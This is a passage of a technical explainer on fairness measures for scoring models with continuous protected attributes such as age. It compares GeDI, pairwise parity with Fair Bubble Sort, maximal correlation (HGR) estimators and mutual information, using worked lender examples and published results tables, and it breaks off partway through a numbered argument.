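The lender can limit the sum of the coefficients or limit each one separately. Separate limits let it permit one kind of dependence and forbid others. For example, it might accept scores that rise steadily by up to 0.1 points per year of age, because older applicants have longer credit records, but forbid a peak in middle age. It would then limit |β₁| to 0.1 and require β₂ to β_k to be zero.

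The second requirement has a simple interpretation. Let b = cov(S, Ŷ)/var(S) be the slope of the best straight line. Once the lender subtracts this line from the scores, the remainder must have no covariance with any of the higher powers of age:

cov(S^j, Ŷ − bS) = 0 for j = 2, …, k.

The lender can then describe the permitted trend with one number, the slope. However, the constraint rules out only shapes that a polynomial of degree k can follow. A narrow dip, such as lower approval rates between 60 and 65, can largely remain under a degree-5 constraint, because small adjustments at other ages are enough to bring the four covariances to zero.

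Giuliani and colleagues tested both kinds of limit with degree-5 polynomials on Crimes, again protecting the share of Black residents. They set the target at 20% of the linear GeDI of the actual crime rates. For random forests and gradient boosting, another method that combines many decision trees, they alternated between fitting the model and moving its training outcomes to nearby values that met the limit. For the neural network, the table shows the results of using a penalty. R² is the share of the variation in crime rates that the predictions explain, and a GeDI of 1 is the level in the original data. All figures are averages for communities kept out of training.

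| Model | Limit on | R² | GeDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | Nothing | 0.63 | 2.03 |
| Random forest | Sum of coefficients | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| Random forest | Each coefficient | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Gradient boosting | Nothing | 0.63 | 2.09 |
| Gradient boosting | Sum of coefficients | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Gradient boosting | Each coefficient | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| Neural network | Nothing | 0.58 | 1.78 |
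| Neural network | Sum of coefficients | 0.45 | 0.98 |
| Neural network | Each coefficient | 0.43 | 0.92 |

The limits removed between 45% and 74% of the dependence in these models' predictions, but they made the models much less accurate and did not hold on new data. The constrained models in the table had GeDI values between 0.18 and 0.24 on the training communities, close to the target of 0.20, but between 0.55 and 0.98 on new communities. With a two-valued race attribute and a single slope, the values on new communities were only 0.24 to 0.32. The failure is therefore probably due in large part to the five coefficients, which are hard to estimate because the powers of one variable are correlated.

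The results on Adult, with age as the protected attribute, were similar. A penalty on each coefficient lowered the neural network's GeDI from 4.12 to 0.91 and left its accuracy at 83%, but no method brought GeDI below 0.51 on new data. Giuliani and colleagues point out that the unconstrained models exaggerated the disparity in the data, which made the target especially hard to reach.

GeDI also works for repeated rankings. *Long-Term Fairness Strategies in Ranking with Continuous Sensitive Attributes*, by Giuliani, Misino and colleagues, applies it to rankings of students in the Canary Islands by mathematics score, which are used to identify those at risk of dropping out. The protected attribute is a numerical index of socioeconomic status. One version of the method multiplies each student's score by a polynomial function of this index and adjusts the function with each new batch of students.

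### Comparing people in pairs

If the lender only needs to rank applicants, it can compare them two at a time. Pairwise parity holds if, for two randomly chosen applicants of different ages, the older one is equally likely to rank above or below the younger one.

Narasimhan, Cotter and colleagues (2019), in *Pairwise Fairness for Ranking and Regression*, defined this condition for groups and explained how to extend it to attributes such as age and income by forming pairs according to who has the higher value. They also defined a version that uses the true outcome, in which the model should order pairs correctly as often when the older applicant is the better risk as when the younger one is. This version is closer to separation than to demographic parity.

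Ferrara, Miyauchi and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Bubble Sort*, turn the simpler condition into a measure. Let N₁ be the number of pairs in which the older applicant ranks higher and N₂ the number in which the younger one does. Kendall's correlation, τ, is the difference between the two as a share of all pairs, and fairness, φ, is 1 minus its absolute value:

τ = (N₁ − N₂) / (n(n − 1)/2), φ = 1 − |τ|.

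A ranking with φ = 1 has perfect pairwise parity. If no two people share an age, φ = 0.72 means that the older person ranks higher in either 64% or 36% of pairs. Ferrara and colleagues' main contribution is an algorithm that corrects an existing ranking. They describe earlier pairwise methods as limited to groups, but the 2019 paper includes a continuous version.

### Fair Bubble Sort

The algorithm starts from the ranking by score and counts N₁ and N₂. If the younger applicant ranks higher in too many pairs, the algorithm swaps a younger applicant with an older one directly below, and repeats this until φ reaches the level the lender requires. The version that takes scores into account always swaps the pair whose scores are closest.

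For example, suppose four applicants aged 30, 40, 50 and 60 score 90, 80, 78 and 60. The younger applicant ranks higher in all six pairs, so φ is 0. The algorithm first swaps the applicants aged 40 and 50, then 30 and 50, then 30 and 40. The ages from top to bottom are now 50, 40, 30 and 60. The older applicant ranks higher in three of the six pairs, so φ is 1, although the 60-year-old is still last.

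Ferrara and colleagues prove that no other ranking reaches the required φ while reversing fewer pairs of the original ranking. Swapping two neighbours reverses only that pair, so it reduces the difference between N₁ and N₂ by exactly 2, which is the most any method can achieve per reversed pair. The algorithm can always find a pair to swap until it reaches the required φ. If no younger applicant were directly above an older one, ages would fall all the way down the list, and the older applicant would rank higher in every pair.

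The theorem counts all reversed pairs equally, whether the two scores differ by 1 point or by 50. Many rankings can tie for the fewest reversals, and some of them place weak applicants above much stronger ones. When each reversal is weighted by the difference between the two scores, as in the example, the algorithm does not always find the ranking with the smallest weighted total. In one special case, where scores are evenly spaced and follow the attribute exactly, its total approaches about 1.21 times a lower bound on the smallest possible total as the list grows. Ferrara and colleagues conjecture that with evenly spaced scores its total is always less than twice the minimum. The worst ratio they found was 1.46 in 699,282 small cases and 1.31 in 542 larger ones with up to 100 people.

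They also tested the algorithm on four real datasets. Before any correction, φ was 0.56 for Crimes, where they ranked communities by violent crime with the poverty rate as the protected attribute. It was 0.72 for COMPAS, a set of risk scores for 7,214 criminal defendants, with age as the protected attribute, 0.85 for law students, and 0.98 for the German credit data. On all four, Fair Bubble Sort reached a given φ at a lower cost than methods that divide the attribute into bins. A version of the rank correction by Feldman and colleagues typically cost 1.3 to 2.1 times as much on the three datasets that started far from parity.

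The choice of measures helps explain this advantage. Fair Bubble Sort works directly on φ and on the score differences that define the cost, whereas the rank correction is designed to give every group the same distribution of scores. Some of the extra cost therefore comes from changes that φ doesn't measure. Some of the rankings are also artificial. In the German data, for instance, the "score" is the size of the loan.

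On the Crimes dataset, the correction lowered a standard index of how well the top ten preserve the original scores from 1 to 0.83, compared with 0.94 for the best binning method. A variant that penalizes swaps near the top more heavily kept the index at 1.00, but it leaves the top ten with almost the same scores as before and achieves parity mainly by reordering the list further down. If only the top ten receive a loan or a job, this variant may make little practical difference.

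Pairwise parity does not detect the U-shaped model's dependence on age. Of any two applicants, the one whose age is further from 54 scores higher, and across all pairs this is the older applicant as often as the younger. φ is therefore 1, and the algorithm would return the ranking unchanged. Ferrara and colleagues acknowledge that their measure captures only monotone dependence, meaning a general tendency for rank to rise or fall with the attribute.

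After full correction, they found that distance correlation, which is zero only under independence, had fallen from 0.57 to 0.36 on Crimes and from 0.41 to 0.23 on COMPAS. They attribute the remaining dependence to non-monotone patterns, but some monotone dependence also remained. Spearman's correlation, the ordinary correlation between two sets of ranks, also measures monotone dependence, and on Crimes it fell only from 0.62 to 0.19. In the example with four applicants, it falls from 1 to 0.2. Kendall's correlation counts every pair equally, while Spearman's gives more weight to pairs that are far apart. Reversing pairs with similar scores requires the smallest score changes, so the algorithm can balance the count this way while the oldest applicants stay near the bottom.

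### When equal averages may be enough

The table shows the values of the measures for the two invented models.

| Measure | U-shaped model | Unequal-spread model |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | 9.2 points | 0 |
| GeDI, degree 1 | 0 | 0 |
| GeDI, degree 2 | Above 0 | 0 |
| 1 − φ (pairwise) | 0 | 0 |

None of these measures detects unequal spread. GDP and GeDI respond only to changes in the average, which is 50 for both groups. Pairwise parity holds because both distributions are symmetric around 50, so a randomly chosen older applicant outscores a young one half the time. Comparing approval rates at a single cut-off can also miss it. At a cut-off of 50, the model approves half of each group, and the disparity appears only when the lender moves the cut-off to 70. *Retiring ΔDP* (2023) notes more generally that equal averages, or equal approval rates at one cut-off, are necessary for independence but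 do not guarantee it.

Giuliani and colleagues reply that another attribute correlated with age might explain the unequal spread and raise no ethical concern, in which case a measure of averages is the right one. Suppose a score is the estimated percentage chance that an applicant will repay, and that half of older applicants and half of young ones would in fact repay. The lender has decades of records for older applicants but very few records for young ones. An accurate model will separate older applicants who would repay from those who wouldn't fairly well, and give most young applicants a score near 50. The lender could equalise the spread only by ignoring some of what it knows about older applicants or learning more about young ones.

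This is a good defence of the model's accuracy, but it may not satisfy a young applicant who would have repaid. With a cut-off of 70, the lender refuses her and everyone else her age because it knows too little about them. Whether that is unfair depends on whether a short record is an acceptable reason for refusal, which no measure of dependence can determine. The case for averages is stronger when the output is an amount, such as a credit limit or the salary recommendations that Petrulionyte and colleagues mention.

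A lender with a fixed cut-off can keep a simple measure and apply it to its decisions instead of its scores. The average decision at each age is the approval rate for that age. In the unequal-spread model with a cut-off of 70 and two groups of equal size, the approval rates are 0% and 25%, and the GDP of the decisions is 12.5 percentage points. This approach requires the lender to know the cut-off in advance. Decisions are also harder to use as a training penalty, because a small change in a score usually leaves the decision unchanged.

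A lender that expects a high cut-off but doesn't know its exact value could ask for more than equal averages and less than full independence. *Demographic Parity Tails for Regression* (Le Nhat, Denis and Hebiri, 2026) enforces parity only in the tails of the distribution. This lender would be concerned with the upper tail, where the unequal-spread model has older applicants and no young ones.

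## Maximal correlation

A lender that wants scores to be fully independent of age needs a measure that also responds to unequal spread. The best known is the maximal correlation, or HGR, which is the largest correlation between any function of age and any function of the score:

HGR(S, Ŷ) = sup ρ(f(S), g(Ŷ)).

Here ρ is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, and sup (the supremum) is the highest value that ρ reaches or approaches over all functions f and g for which f(S) and g(Ŷ) have finite, nonzero variance. For example, f(S) might be the square of age, or 1 for applicants aged 60 to 65 and 0 for everyone else. Similarly, g(Ŷ) might be the score itself, or 1 for scores above a cut-off and 0 for the rest.

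### Zero only under independence

If age and score are independent, so are f(S) and g(Ŷ) for every f and g, and HGR is zero. To see the converse, let f be 1 for ages in some set A and 0 otherwise, and let g be 1 for scores in some set B and 0 otherwise. Their covariance is

P(S ∈ A and Ŷ ∈ B) − P(S ∈ A) × P(Ŷ ∈ B).

If HGR is zero, this difference must be zero for every A and B, which is what independence means.

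At the other extreme, HGR is 1 whenever the score is a function of age, whatever the function's shape. Suppose Ŷ = S², where S is symmetric about zero. The covariance of S and Ŷ is E[S³] − E[S]E[S²]. By symmetry, E[S³] and E[S] are both zero, so the Pearson correlation is zero. But with f(s) = s² and g(y) = y, f(S) and g(Ŷ) are identical, so HGR is 1. The U-shaped model is an example of this, with S equal to age minus 54.

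The unequal-spread model has an HGR of about 0.77 if the two groups are equal in size, so HGR detects the dependence that GDP, GeDI and pairwise parity all miss. The best f separates older applicants from young ones, and the best g separates scores outside the range 40 to 60 from those inside it. Only older applicants score outside that range, and three quarters of them do.

*The Randomized Dependence Coefficient* (Lopez-Paz, Hennig and Schölkopf, 2013) lists seven properties that the mathematician Alfréd Rényi thought a dependence measure should have. HGR has all seven. One is that recoding either variable without merging values leaves HGR unchanged. HGR is therefore the same whether the lender records age in years, in days or as a distance from 54, a choice that did affect GeDI. Another is that when the two variables jointly follow a bell curve, HGR equals the absolute value of the Pearson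 correlation.

A low HGR also limits disparities in any decision based on the score. *Task-tailored Pre-processing* (Sohn, Lin and Song, 2026) proves that a function of the features cannot have a higher HGR with the protected attribute than the features themselves have. By the same reasoning, approvals at any cut-off cannot have a higher HGR with age than the scores have. If the lender splits its applicants by age into two groups of equal size, their approval rates can differ by at most the HGR, so an HGR of 0.1 allows a gap of at most 10 percentage points. The limit is looser for groups of unequal size.

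### Why the sample version fails

All of this is true of the population, but the lender has only a sample. Suppose four applicants aged 25, 40, 61 and 78 score 62, 35, 80 and 51, and age has nothing to do with the scores. Let f(25) = 62, f(40) = 35, f(61) = 80 and f(78) = 51. Then f(S) equals the score for every applicant, so the correlation is 1. This works for any number of applicants as long as no two share an age. Rounding ages to whole years does not prevent it if all the scores are different, because g can then turn each score into that applicant's age. As Lopez-Paz and colleagues note, the sample version of HGR is always 1 for continuous variables, even independent ones.

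Every usable estimator therefore has to restrict f and g, and the restriction affects the estimate. If g can only be a polynomial, the estimate for the unequal-spread model is too low even with unlimited data, because a polynomial cannot jump at scores of 40 and 60. The estimate is 0.59 for polynomials of degree 2 and 0.69 for degree 5. In small samples, flexible functions make the estimate too high. Even if scores are independent of age, the best degree-5 polynomial in age will by chance have a correlation of about 0.07 with the scores of 1,000 applicants, and about 0.16 in a training batch of 200.

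### Singular values and the chi-squared bound

When age and score take only a few values each, the lender can calculate HGR from a table of shares, using a result that Hans Witsenhausen published in 1975. It divides each share by the square root of the product of its row and column totals:

Q(s, y) = P(s, y) / √(P(s) × P(y)).

The singular values of this matrix describe how strongly it stretches vectors in different directions. The largest is always 1 and corresponds to constant functions, which carry no information. The second largest, σ₂, is HGR.

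In the unequal-spread model, 50% of all applicants are young and score between 40 and 60, and no young applicants score outside that range. Another 12.5% are older and score inside it, and the remaining 37.5% are older and score outside it. The entries of Q are 0.894 and 0 for young applicants, and 0.224 and 0.866 for older ones. Its singular values are 1 and 0.77.

*Rényi Fair Inference* (2019) used HGR as a training penalty for categorical attributes. On three datasets, logistic regression lost less accuracy with this penalty than with penalties based on Pearson correlation or HSIC, a measure built from similarities between pairs of data points. The paper leaves continuous attributes to future work.

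For continuous attributes, Mary and colleagues avoid calculating σ₂ by adding up the squares of all the entries of Q. The total equals the sum of all the squared singular values, so subtracting 1 leaves a quantity that is never smaller than HGR²:

χ² = Σ Q(s, y)² − 1 = σ₂² + σ₃² + … ≥ HGR².

This is the chi-squared divergence between the actual joint distribution and the one expected under independence. With two age groups there are only two singular values, so χ² equals HGR² (0.6 in the example). For continuous variables, integrals replace the sums and the bound can be loose. If age and score jointly follow a bell curve with correlation ρ, HGR² is ρ² and χ² is ρ²/(1 − ρ²). At ρ = 0.3 these are 0.09 and 0.10, but at ρ = 0.9 they are 0.81 and 4.26. The bound is therefore close to HGR² when a model is nearly fair, but greatly overstates it when dependence is strong.

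To calculate χ², Mary and colleagues smooth the data in each batch into an estimated density and evaluate it on a grid, then add χ² to the loss as a penalty. Their experiments concern separation, so they compute χ² among people with the same outcome and combine the results across outcomes. On the Crimes data, neural networks trained in batches of 200 became fairer with a smaller increase in error than linear regression did, and the penalty worked smoothly with small batches.

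Their results for two-valued attributes are easier to interpret. Among people with a positive outcome, they compared the share that the model classified correctly in each of the two groups. On Adult, the penalty reduced the gap between the groups from 14 to 3 percentage points and accuracy from 84% to 83%. On the German credit data it reduced the gap only from 47 to 25 points, and both figures varied widely between runs. A method by Donini and colleagues that constrains the gap directly left a gap of 5 points on the same data, with the same accuracy of 73%. Mary and colleagues acknowledge that small datasets are difficult for their method, and the German data have 1,000 records, as many as the lender has.

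The density estimate has no random step, so the same data always give the same value. But the value depends on the grid and the smoothing width, and Giuliani and colleagues call the method ambiguous unless researchers report such details. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2020), in *A Maximal Correlation Approach to Imposing Fairness in Machine Learning*, also note that a grid scales poorly when there are several protected attributes. They penalise the sum of several singular values, because a penalty on σ₂ alone ignores weaker patterns of dependence.

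### Neural networks as adversaries

Grari, Ruf and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Neural Réyni Minimization for Continuous Features*, object that the chi-squared bound can penalise useful models too heavily. They estimate HGR directly, with one neural network for f and another for g. Each training step has four parts:

1. Draw a batch of applicants and compute f(S) and g(Ŷ) for each.
2. Rescale both sets of values to have mean 0 and variance 1 within the batch.
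3. Average the products f(S) × g(Ŷ). This average, J, is the correlation.
4. Adjust f and g to raise J, and adjust the scoring model to lower its prediction loss plus λ × J.

This is adversarial training with a stronger adversary than the one that only predicts the applicant's age and so misses the U-shaped pattern. The network f can convert age into the squared distance from 54, which the score reveals exactly. *Learning Unbiased Representations via Rényi Minimization* (Grari, El Hajouji et al., 2020) proves more generally that a model can defeat an adversary that predicts the protected attribute, such as age, by making the attribute's average the same at every score, which does not guarantee demographic parity.

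The 2019 paper also estimates χ² with a single neural network, which assigns a number h to each pair of an age and a score. Training maximises the average of h over real pairs minus the average of h + h²/4 over randomly shuffled pairs. The maximum possible value of this difference is χ², but a network cannot represent every function, so the estimate can fall short of χ² and is no longer guaranteed to be above HGR². It stayed above HGR² in tests on Gaussian data.

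The researchers first tried these methods on an invented home insurance scheme in which the price had a curved relationship with the policyholder's age but a Pearson correlation close to zero. With penalties chosen to bring HGR down to about 0.05, the neural methods and the method of Mary and colleagues all produced prices close to 226 euros at every age, and each raised the squared error by about 10%.

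They then used three real datasets, training on 80% of the records and testing on the rest, and repeated this five times. On 36,311 motor insurance policies, with the driver's age as the protected attribute, penalising the neural HGR estimate lowered it from 0.201 to 0.072 and raised the error only from 0.945 to 0.971. On about 74,000 US census tracts, with the share of women as the protected attribute, the estimate fell from 0.212 to 0.057, but the error in predicting child poverty nearly doubled, from 0.274 to 0.526.

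The results for Crimes, where the protected attribute was the share of an ethnic group in each community, show how much the estimators disagree. Each row of the table describes one set of predictions, and the last three columns give three estimates of its HGR.

| Training penalty | Squared error | HGR, neural | HGR, density | HGR, random sinusoids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.384 | 0.732 | 0.525 | 0.731 |
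| Neural HGR | 0.781 | 0.356 | 0.097 | 0.171 |
| Neural χ² | 0.785 | 0.385 | 0.106 | 0.184 |
| Density χ² (Mary and colleagues) | 0.778 | 0.371 | 0.115 | 0.177 |

The three penalties gave similar results, but the neural estimate was more than three times the density estimate for the same predictions. An auditor with a limit of 0.2 would reject all three penalised models using the neural estimate and accept them using either of the other two estimates.

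Grari and colleagues say that none of these estimates is fully reliable, so they add another check. They divide the test records into 50 groups of equal size by the protected attribute and average the distance between each group's mean prediction and the overall mean. By this measure, the neural HGR penalty did best on Crimes, with 0.039 compared with 0.064 for the method of Mary and colleagues. However, the check is essentially GDP with bins, so it cannot detect differences in spread, and each Crimes group contained only about eight communities.

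The researchers trust the neural estimator partly because of a test on artificial data. They generated 500 pairs from each of four curved relationships and added increasing amounts of noise. Without noise, the neural estimator found the correct HGR of 1 in all four cases, while the other two estimators had difficulty with the two most irregular relationships. With noise, the neural estimate was always the highest. Both the 2019 paper and the published version, *Fairness-Aware Neural Rényi Minimization for Continuous Features* by Grari, Lamprier and Detyniecki, conclude that it was also the most accurate, because an estimator with restricted functions cannot exceed the true value.

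That argument holds for the population but not for a sample. On 500 distinct pairs, the unrestricted maximum is 1, so an estimate below that maximum can still exceed the population value. A flexible network can do this by fitting the noise, in which case the highest estimate may be the worst.

The results also vary between runs, because training starts from random weights and uses random batches. The 2020 paper on representations reports that, on Crimes, the neural estimate after training was 0.356 (standard deviation 0.063) with the neural penalty and 0.371 (standard deviation 0.116) with the penalty of Mary and colleagues. With only five runs, this difference means little.

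That paper applies the penalty to a representation, the list of numbers that a network computes from the features before it makes a prediction. On the COMPAS data, this lowered the HGR of the predictions from 0.363 to 0.063, while penalizing the predictions themselves lowered it to 0.147. Both versions reduced accuracy from 69% to about 60%. Penalizing the representation also lowered HGR more on a dataset of credit card defaults, but the two versions hardly differed on the other three datasets.

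Sohn and colleagues' result implies that a penalty on the representation is stricter than necessary, so the advantage may seem surprising. A representation can depend on age in ways that the final score ignores, and removing that dependence may discard useful information. Sohn and colleagues direct this criticism at methods that make the data fair without considering the prediction task. Here the representation and the predictor were trained together, which probably limits how much useful information is lost.

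### Random sinusoids

The randomized dependence coefficient (RDC) of Lopez-Paz and colleagues limits f and g to weighted sums of a few sine and cosine waves with random frequencies and shifts. It first replaces each age and each score by its rank, so that only the order of values matters, and applies the waves to the ranks. It then uses canonical correlation analysis, a standard calculation, to find the weights that give the highest correlation between the sum of age waves and the sum of score waves. The number of random frequencies, usually ten for each variable, must be small compared with the sample size, or the correlation will again be close to 1 by chance.

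Lopez-Paz and colleagues tested how often RDC could distinguish dependent from independent data. They used eight relationships, each with 500 samples of 500 pairs and a range of noise levels. RDC did well on circles and mixtures of waves. It did worse on straight lines, where its flexibility led it to fit noise, and on a step, which smooth waves approximate poorly. The step is more worrying for a lender, because a rule that changes abruptly at a certain age produces that shape.

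The fairness studies described here use RDC only to check finished models, not as a training penalty. Because RDC relies on random waves, two auditors with the same data can get different values unless they use the same random seed.

### Polynomials

Giuliani and Lombardi (2025), in *Robust Non-Linear Correlations via Polynomial Regression*, restrict f and g to polynomials. Their estimator, HGR-KB, requires the user to choose a degree h for age and a degree k for the score. It then finds the coefficients α and β that maximise the correlation between

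α₁S + α₂S² + … + α_h S^h and β₁Ŷ + β₂Ŷ² + … + β_k Ŷ^k.

They show that this is equivalent to a least-squares problem. The algorithm centres every power on its mean, then makes the two polynomials as close as possible while keeping the variance of the second at 1. The constraint prevents the trivial solution in which all coefficients are zero.

A faster variant, HGR-SK, transforms only one variable at a time. It uses ordinary regression to fit the score with a polynomial in age, then age with a polynomial in the score, and takes the higher of the two correlations. HGR-SK detects both of the lender's invented models, the U-shaped one through the first fit and the unequal-spread one through the second. It fails when both variables need a transformation, as when the data points form a circle.

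Polynomials also make it easier to see what kind of dependence the estimator has found. A lender can plot f against age and g against the score, or read the coefficients. A large coefficient on the square of age, for instance, suggests that the middle-aged differ from both the young and the old. Neural networks allow the plots but have no readable coefficients, and the density method provides neither plots nor coefficients.

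#### Tests of noise and bias

Giuliani and Lombardi generated data from known relationships, added noise, and compared each estimate with a reference value, the correlation obtained from the transformations that match the known relationship. They used ten samples of noise and ran each estimator ten times. Most estimators gave similar values. The density estimator's values were often too low. HGR-KB, with degree 5 on both sides, was close to the reference except for y = sin(x²), which oscillates too many times for a degree-5 polynomial to fit.

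The neural estimator exceeded the reference on the circular data. That alone would not prove overestimation, because the reference transformations may not be the best ones when the data are noisy. But the high correlations did not hold when the transformations the networks had learned were applied to new data from the same source. This is direct evidence of overfitting, and it undermines the earlier argument that the highest estimate is the most accurate. HGR-KB was less stable at degree 5 than at degree 2, mainly near the edges of the data, where a lender has the fewest applicants.

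In a separate test with 30 random seeds, HGR-KB gave the same result every time. The neural estimates fluctuated strongly, and RDC fluctuated slightly with a few irregular peaks. HGR-KB and HGR-SK are reproducible once the user reports the degrees, and the code is public.

#### Choosing the degree

Raising either degree can never lower HGR-KB, so the user can increase the degrees until the value stops rising. Giuliani and Lombardi did this for income and child poverty in census data, the share of white residents and violent crime in Crimes, and age and income in Adult. In all three cases, degrees near 3 gave nearly as high a correlation as higher degrees did.

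This result describes real outcomes rather than the predictions of a model trained under a penalty. As with GeDI, a penalty on low-degree polynomials can leave narrow dips in place, so an auditor should check the finished model with higher-degree polynomials or a different estimator.

#### Results in training

In the training experiments, Giuliani and Lombardi penalised HGR only when it exceeded a chosen limit τ:

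prediction loss + λ × max(0, HGR − τ).

The algorithm raises λ automatically while the model is over the limit. The table shows accuracy on data kept out of training, with the HGR estimate on the same data in brackets. Accuracy is R² for Census and Crimes, and for Adult it is the probability that a randomly chosen high earner scores above a randomly chosen low earner.

| Dataset | Limit τ | No penalty | HGR-KB | HGR-SK | Neural HGR |
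|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 0.4 | 0.69 | 0.20 (0.36) | 0.22 (0.36) | 0.19 (0.35) |
| Crimes | 0.3 | 0.52 | 0.27 (0.37) | 0.27 (0.36) | 0.28 (0.46) |
| Adult | 0.2 | 0.91 | 0.88 (0.19) | 0.87 (0.20) | 0.88 (0.20) |

Accuracy varied with the dataset but hardly with the choice of penalty. Protecting age on Adult reduced accuracy only slightly. On Census, where the protected attribute was income and the outcome was child poverty, the penalty removed most of the model's predictive power, as expected given how closely the two are related.

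All three penalties met the limit on Census and Adult. On Crimes they met it in training but exceeded it on new communities, the neural penalty by the most. The figures in brackets are not strictly comparable, because each penalty has its own estimator. If the neural estimator tends to overestimate dependence, part of the neural penalty's excess on Crimes comes from the measurement rather than the model.

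### Scale and spread

Giuliani and colleagues raise two objections to HGR itself, which would apply even if the lender could measure it perfectly.

First, HGR, unlike GeDI, ignores scale. In an extreme case, a model that gives each applicant 50 points plus a thousandth of a point per year of age has an HGR of 1, although its scores differ by less than a tenth of a point between ages 18 and 90.

Whether this is a fault depends on how the lender uses the scores. If it refuses the lowest-scoring fifth of applicants, compressing the scores doesn't change who is refused. HGR should therefore stay the same, as it does, whereas GDP and GeDI would fall as if fairness had improved. If the lender sets credit limits in proportion to the score, halving the gaps between scores also halves the differences in credit, but HGR doesn't reflect this improvement.

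Giuliani (2025), in *Detection and Enforcement of Non-Linear Correlations for Fair and Robust Machine Learning*, shows that HGR and GeDI are equivalent up to a scaling factor that depends on the data. The linear case is simple, since the slope of the best straight line is the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the standard deviations:

GeDI = |ρ| × sd(Ŷ) / sd(S).

A lender that records the spread of its scores can therefore convert one measure into the other. The objection remains, though, because the conversion factor shrinks with the spread. A fixed limit on HGR allows large gaps in points when scores are widely spread, but only small gaps when scores are close together.

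The second objection is that HGR also counts dependence that leaves average scores unchanged. A lender concerned only with averages can keep the correlation scale and fix g(Ŷ) = Ŷ, so that only age is transformed. A theorem in Grari et al. (2020) implies that the correlation is highest when f is the average score at each age. This correlation is the square root of the ratio of DPVar to the variance of the scores.

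Comparing this restricted version with full HGR shows what kind of dependence is present. For the U-shaped model both are 1, because age completely determines the score. For the unequal-spread model the restricted version is 0 and full HGR is 0.77, so the lender would know that average scores are equal and that it needs to look at the spread.

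## Mutual information and density ratios

Maximal correlation measures the strongest single link between age and score. Mutual information takes account of every departure from independence. It compares how common each combination of age and score is with how common it would be if the two were independent:

I(Ŷ; S) = E[log( p(Ŷ, S) / (p(Ŷ) × p(S)) )].

Here p(Ŷ, S) is the joint density of score and age, p(Ŷ) and p(S) are their separate densities, and the average is over applicants. If score and age are independent, the ratio is 1 everywhere, so its logarithm and the average are both 0. Otherwise the average is positive. The result is in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base-2 logarithms.

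Suppose half of the lender's applicants are under 40, and the lender approves 60% of them and 40% of the rest. The shares of all applicants are:

| | Approved | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 40 or over | 0.20 | 0.30 |

Under independence each cell would contain 0.25. The ratios are therefore 1.2 in the two larger cells, which hold 60% of applicants, and 0.8 in the other two:

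I = 0.6 × log 1.2 + 0.4 × log 0.8 ≈ 0.020 nats.

This is small for a gap of 20 percentage points. When the groups are equal in size, mutual information in a table like this one is about half the square of the gap, so a 10-point gap gives only 0.005 nats.

The unequal-spread model has a mutual information of 0.38 nats if the two groups are equal in size. For the U-shaped model, mutual information is infinite because age is continuous and determines the score exactly. Like HGR, mutual information does not change when the variables are rescaled.

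Low mutual information limits the gap between groups that any decision rule can produce. *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* (Gupta, Ferber and colleagues, 2021) proves this for attributes with two or more categories. For two groups of equal size, the table above shows the extreme case, so if mutual information is 0.020 nats, no rule based on the score can produce a gap of more than 20 points. The guarantee also holds for mutual information with exact age, because splitting applicants at the median age cannot add information. But to rule out gaps above 5 points, an auditor must show that mutual information is below about 0.00125 nats, which requires a very precise estimate.

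### Ratios where data are scarce

The lender has to estimate the densities, and small errors affect their ratio most where the densities are low. Suppose five of the 1,000 applicants are over 85 and a tenth of all scores are above 80. If age and score were independent, the lender would expect 0.5 applicants over 85 with a score above 80. The estimated ratio is 2 if there is one such applicant and 0 if there are none.

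These chance deviations add up instead of cancelling. If the lender sorts 1,000 applicants into ten age bands and ten score bands, the estimated mutual information will be about 0.04 nats on average even when age and score are independent, twice the value for the 20-point gap. In a training batch of 200 it is roughly 0.2 nats, which is a concern for any penalty computed batch by batch. *MIFair* (2026), which generalises an early mutual-information penalty called Prejudice Remover, computes its penalty this way. With a two-by-two table, the excess for a batch of 200 is only about 0.0025 nats.

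Some fairness measures average the density ratio itself instead of its logarithm, which makes them more fragile. In the unequal-spread model, dividing the density of older applicants' scores by that of young applicants' scores gives an infinite ratio at scores that only older applicants get, so the average is also infinite. Dividing the other way round gives an average of 2.5. Mutual information is 0.38 nats whichever group comes first.

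### Predicting age from the score

Steinberg and colleagues avoid estimating the density of scores. By Bayes' rule, the ratio in the definition equals P(S | Ŷ)/P(S), which is how much the score raises or lowers the probability of an applicant's group. They train a classifier to predict the group from the score and compute

I ≈ (1/n) Σ log( ρ(Sᵢ | Ŷᵢ) / P(Sᵢ) ).

Here ρ(Sᵢ | Ŷᵢ) is the probability that the classifier assigns to applicant i's actual group, and P(Sᵢ) is that group's share of the data. Dividing by the entropy of the attribute, the largest value the mutual information can take, gives a scale from 0 to 1.

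They tested the estimator on 1,000 simulated records, using a classifier that could fit curved relationships. When only the spread of the scores differed between the two groups, the normalised estimate was 0.082, although the classifier's balanced accuracy was 0.50, no better than guessing. The classifier's probabilities therefore contained information that its accuracy did not show. When the scores were fair, the estimate was −0.003. Estimates from held-out data can fall below zero even though true mutual information is never negative.

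A low estimate is hard to interpret, however. Steinberg and colleagues acknowledge that when the classifier predicts badly, it is difficult to tell whether the scores are fair or the classifier is unsuitable.

Using this estimate as a penalty means refitting the classifier every time the scoring model changes. In *Fast Fair Regression via Efficient Approximations of Mutual Information*, Steinberg, Reid and colleagues (2020) avoid a separate training run each time by using a least-squares classifier, whose best weights come from a formula. Both papers cover only categorical attributes.

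For separation, *FairReweighing* extends the approach to continuous attributes by replacing the classifiers with linear regressions that predict the attribute. If the lender fits a straight line that predicts age from the score, and treats both age and the errors as normally distributed, the estimate of mutual information is −½ log(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the ordinary correlation. This estimate is zero for both of the invented models, so the lender gains nothing over ordinary correlation.

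Neural networks can fit more complicated relationships. MINE trains a network T that assigns a number to each pair of an age and a score. It maximises the average of T over real pairs, minus the logarithm of the average of exp(T) over randomly shuffled pairs. The highest possible value is the mutual information. InfoNCE trains a network to pick each item's real partner from a set that also contains random alternatives.

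### Why a low estimate doesn't certify fairness

Given unlimited data, none of these classifiers and networks can report more than the true mutual information, because they only count the dependence they find. They are lower bounds. Gupta and colleagues object to minimising such bounds, as do Elhabebe, El-Baz and Liu (2026) in *FairEnc*, which describes a method for making glaucoma detection fairer. Their argument can be set out in five steps:

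1. The true mutual information is the estimate plus a shortfall, the dependence that the estimator fails to find.
2. Training with a penalty pushes the scoring model to lower the estimate.
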